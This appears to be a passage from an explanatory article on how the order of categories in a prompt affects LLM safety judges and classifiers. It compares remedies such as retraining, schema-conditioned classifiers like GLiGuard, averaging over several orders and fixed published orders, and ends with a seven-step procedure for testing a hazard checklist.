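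Khan and L used the same principle as set-based prompting when they retrained Laya. Order effects fell more than in any other test, but this test used only multiple-choice questions and one small model. The approach requires access to the model's internal workings, so a team that rents a judge from a commercial provider can't use it. A model may also become less accurate when it processes a prompt in a way it wasn't originally trained to. Rules that refer to each other, for example through exceptions, may be harder to apply if the model has to interpret each one in isolation.

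GLiGuard partly solves the problem. It is a schema-conditioned classifier, a model that takes a list of labels along with the text and scores each label instead of writing an answer. It can score 14 harm categories, 11 ways of tricking a model and the overall verdict in a single step. Since it writes nothing, no earlier answer can influence a later one. Each label's score can also depend on every other label and the whole text, so the first category isn't at a disadvantage.

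GLiGuard's scores can still depend on the order of the labels, because the model encodes their positions, as Laya did before it was retrained. Zaratiana and colleagues shuffled the labels, which may have reduced the problem, but only a test would show by how much.

Another option is to run the model under several orders, which is practical because the model is small. It processes a short text in 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 for the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B. Five orders would take about 130 milliseconds, less than a third of the time Qwen3Guard-8B needs for one. The smaller model's average F1 on prompts was 87.7, which was 1.7 points below the best model in the comparison.

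### Using one order for each text

Many teams will run each text only once, regardless of the evidence on averaging. They can use the same order every time or draw a new random order for each text.

Randomizing the order each time turns a steady advantage for some categories into chance variation. Over 10,000 chatbot replies, the effects of different orders largely cancel out, so the share of flagged replies is close to what full averaging would give. But each verdict depends on order as much as before, and a user's blocked message might have been allowed under a different order.

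In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe free software that shuffles the answer options for each rubric question by default. It calculates each shuffle from a stored number, so a rerun uses the same orders. They compared three judges with and without shuffling, collecting 480 answers per judge in each condition. Without shuffling, accuracy was 0.4 points lower for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.3 points lower for GPT-5.4-nano, but 4.6 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B. Each setup ran only once, and Llama-3.1-8B was right less than a quarter of the time in both conditions, so the results don't show that shuffling generally helps or harms accuracy.

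Using a fixed order does not reduce the bias, but it ensures that the same text always gets the same prompt. If everyone who uses a checklist publishes its order along with its wording, two companies can compare their figures without wondering whether a different order caused the gap. Outsiders can also check the results.

Choosing the fixed order by accuracy on labelled texts is reasonable, but the chosen order needs a second test on new texts. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good orders on 200 texts, and any two orders disagree on 7% of the texts purely by chance. The best order would then look about 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the average one.

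### A procedure for running a hazard checklist

The following steps combine the measurements and remedies with the best support.

1. Write each category so that it makes sense anywhere in the list. Replace phrases like "the harms above" with names, state any priorities in words, and add a borderline example on each side where there is room. Give every category a permanent name for the logs.

2. Choose one order as the standard and publish it with the full prompt, including the order in which the judge has to write its answers.

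3. Collect about 500 texts that people have labelled, with plenty near the judge's own cut-off. Run the standard order at least three times and five or more random orders once each, with the calls mixed together in one random sequence. Keep the order of the answers fixed, or shuffle it separately, so that its effect doesn't mix with that of the list.

4. Compare the flip rate between orders with the flip rate between reruns, and count the changes from safe to unsafe separately from those in the other direction. Look at each category as well as the overall verdict. If the orders differ no more than the reruns do, the standard order alone is enough.

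5. If order clearly matters, run doubtful texts under three to five fixed orders and average the probability of "unsafe". Use the labelled texts to set the cut-off after averaging, since a cut-off chosen for one order may no longer be right. Check on new labelled texts that the averaged verdicts are more accurate than those from the standard order.

6. When a decision depends on one particular category, such as a report to the police or a suspended account, ask about that category in a separate call and have a person review close cases.

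7. Repeat the test whenever the model, the policy or the output format changes, and rerun a random sample of confident verdicts under other orders from time to time.
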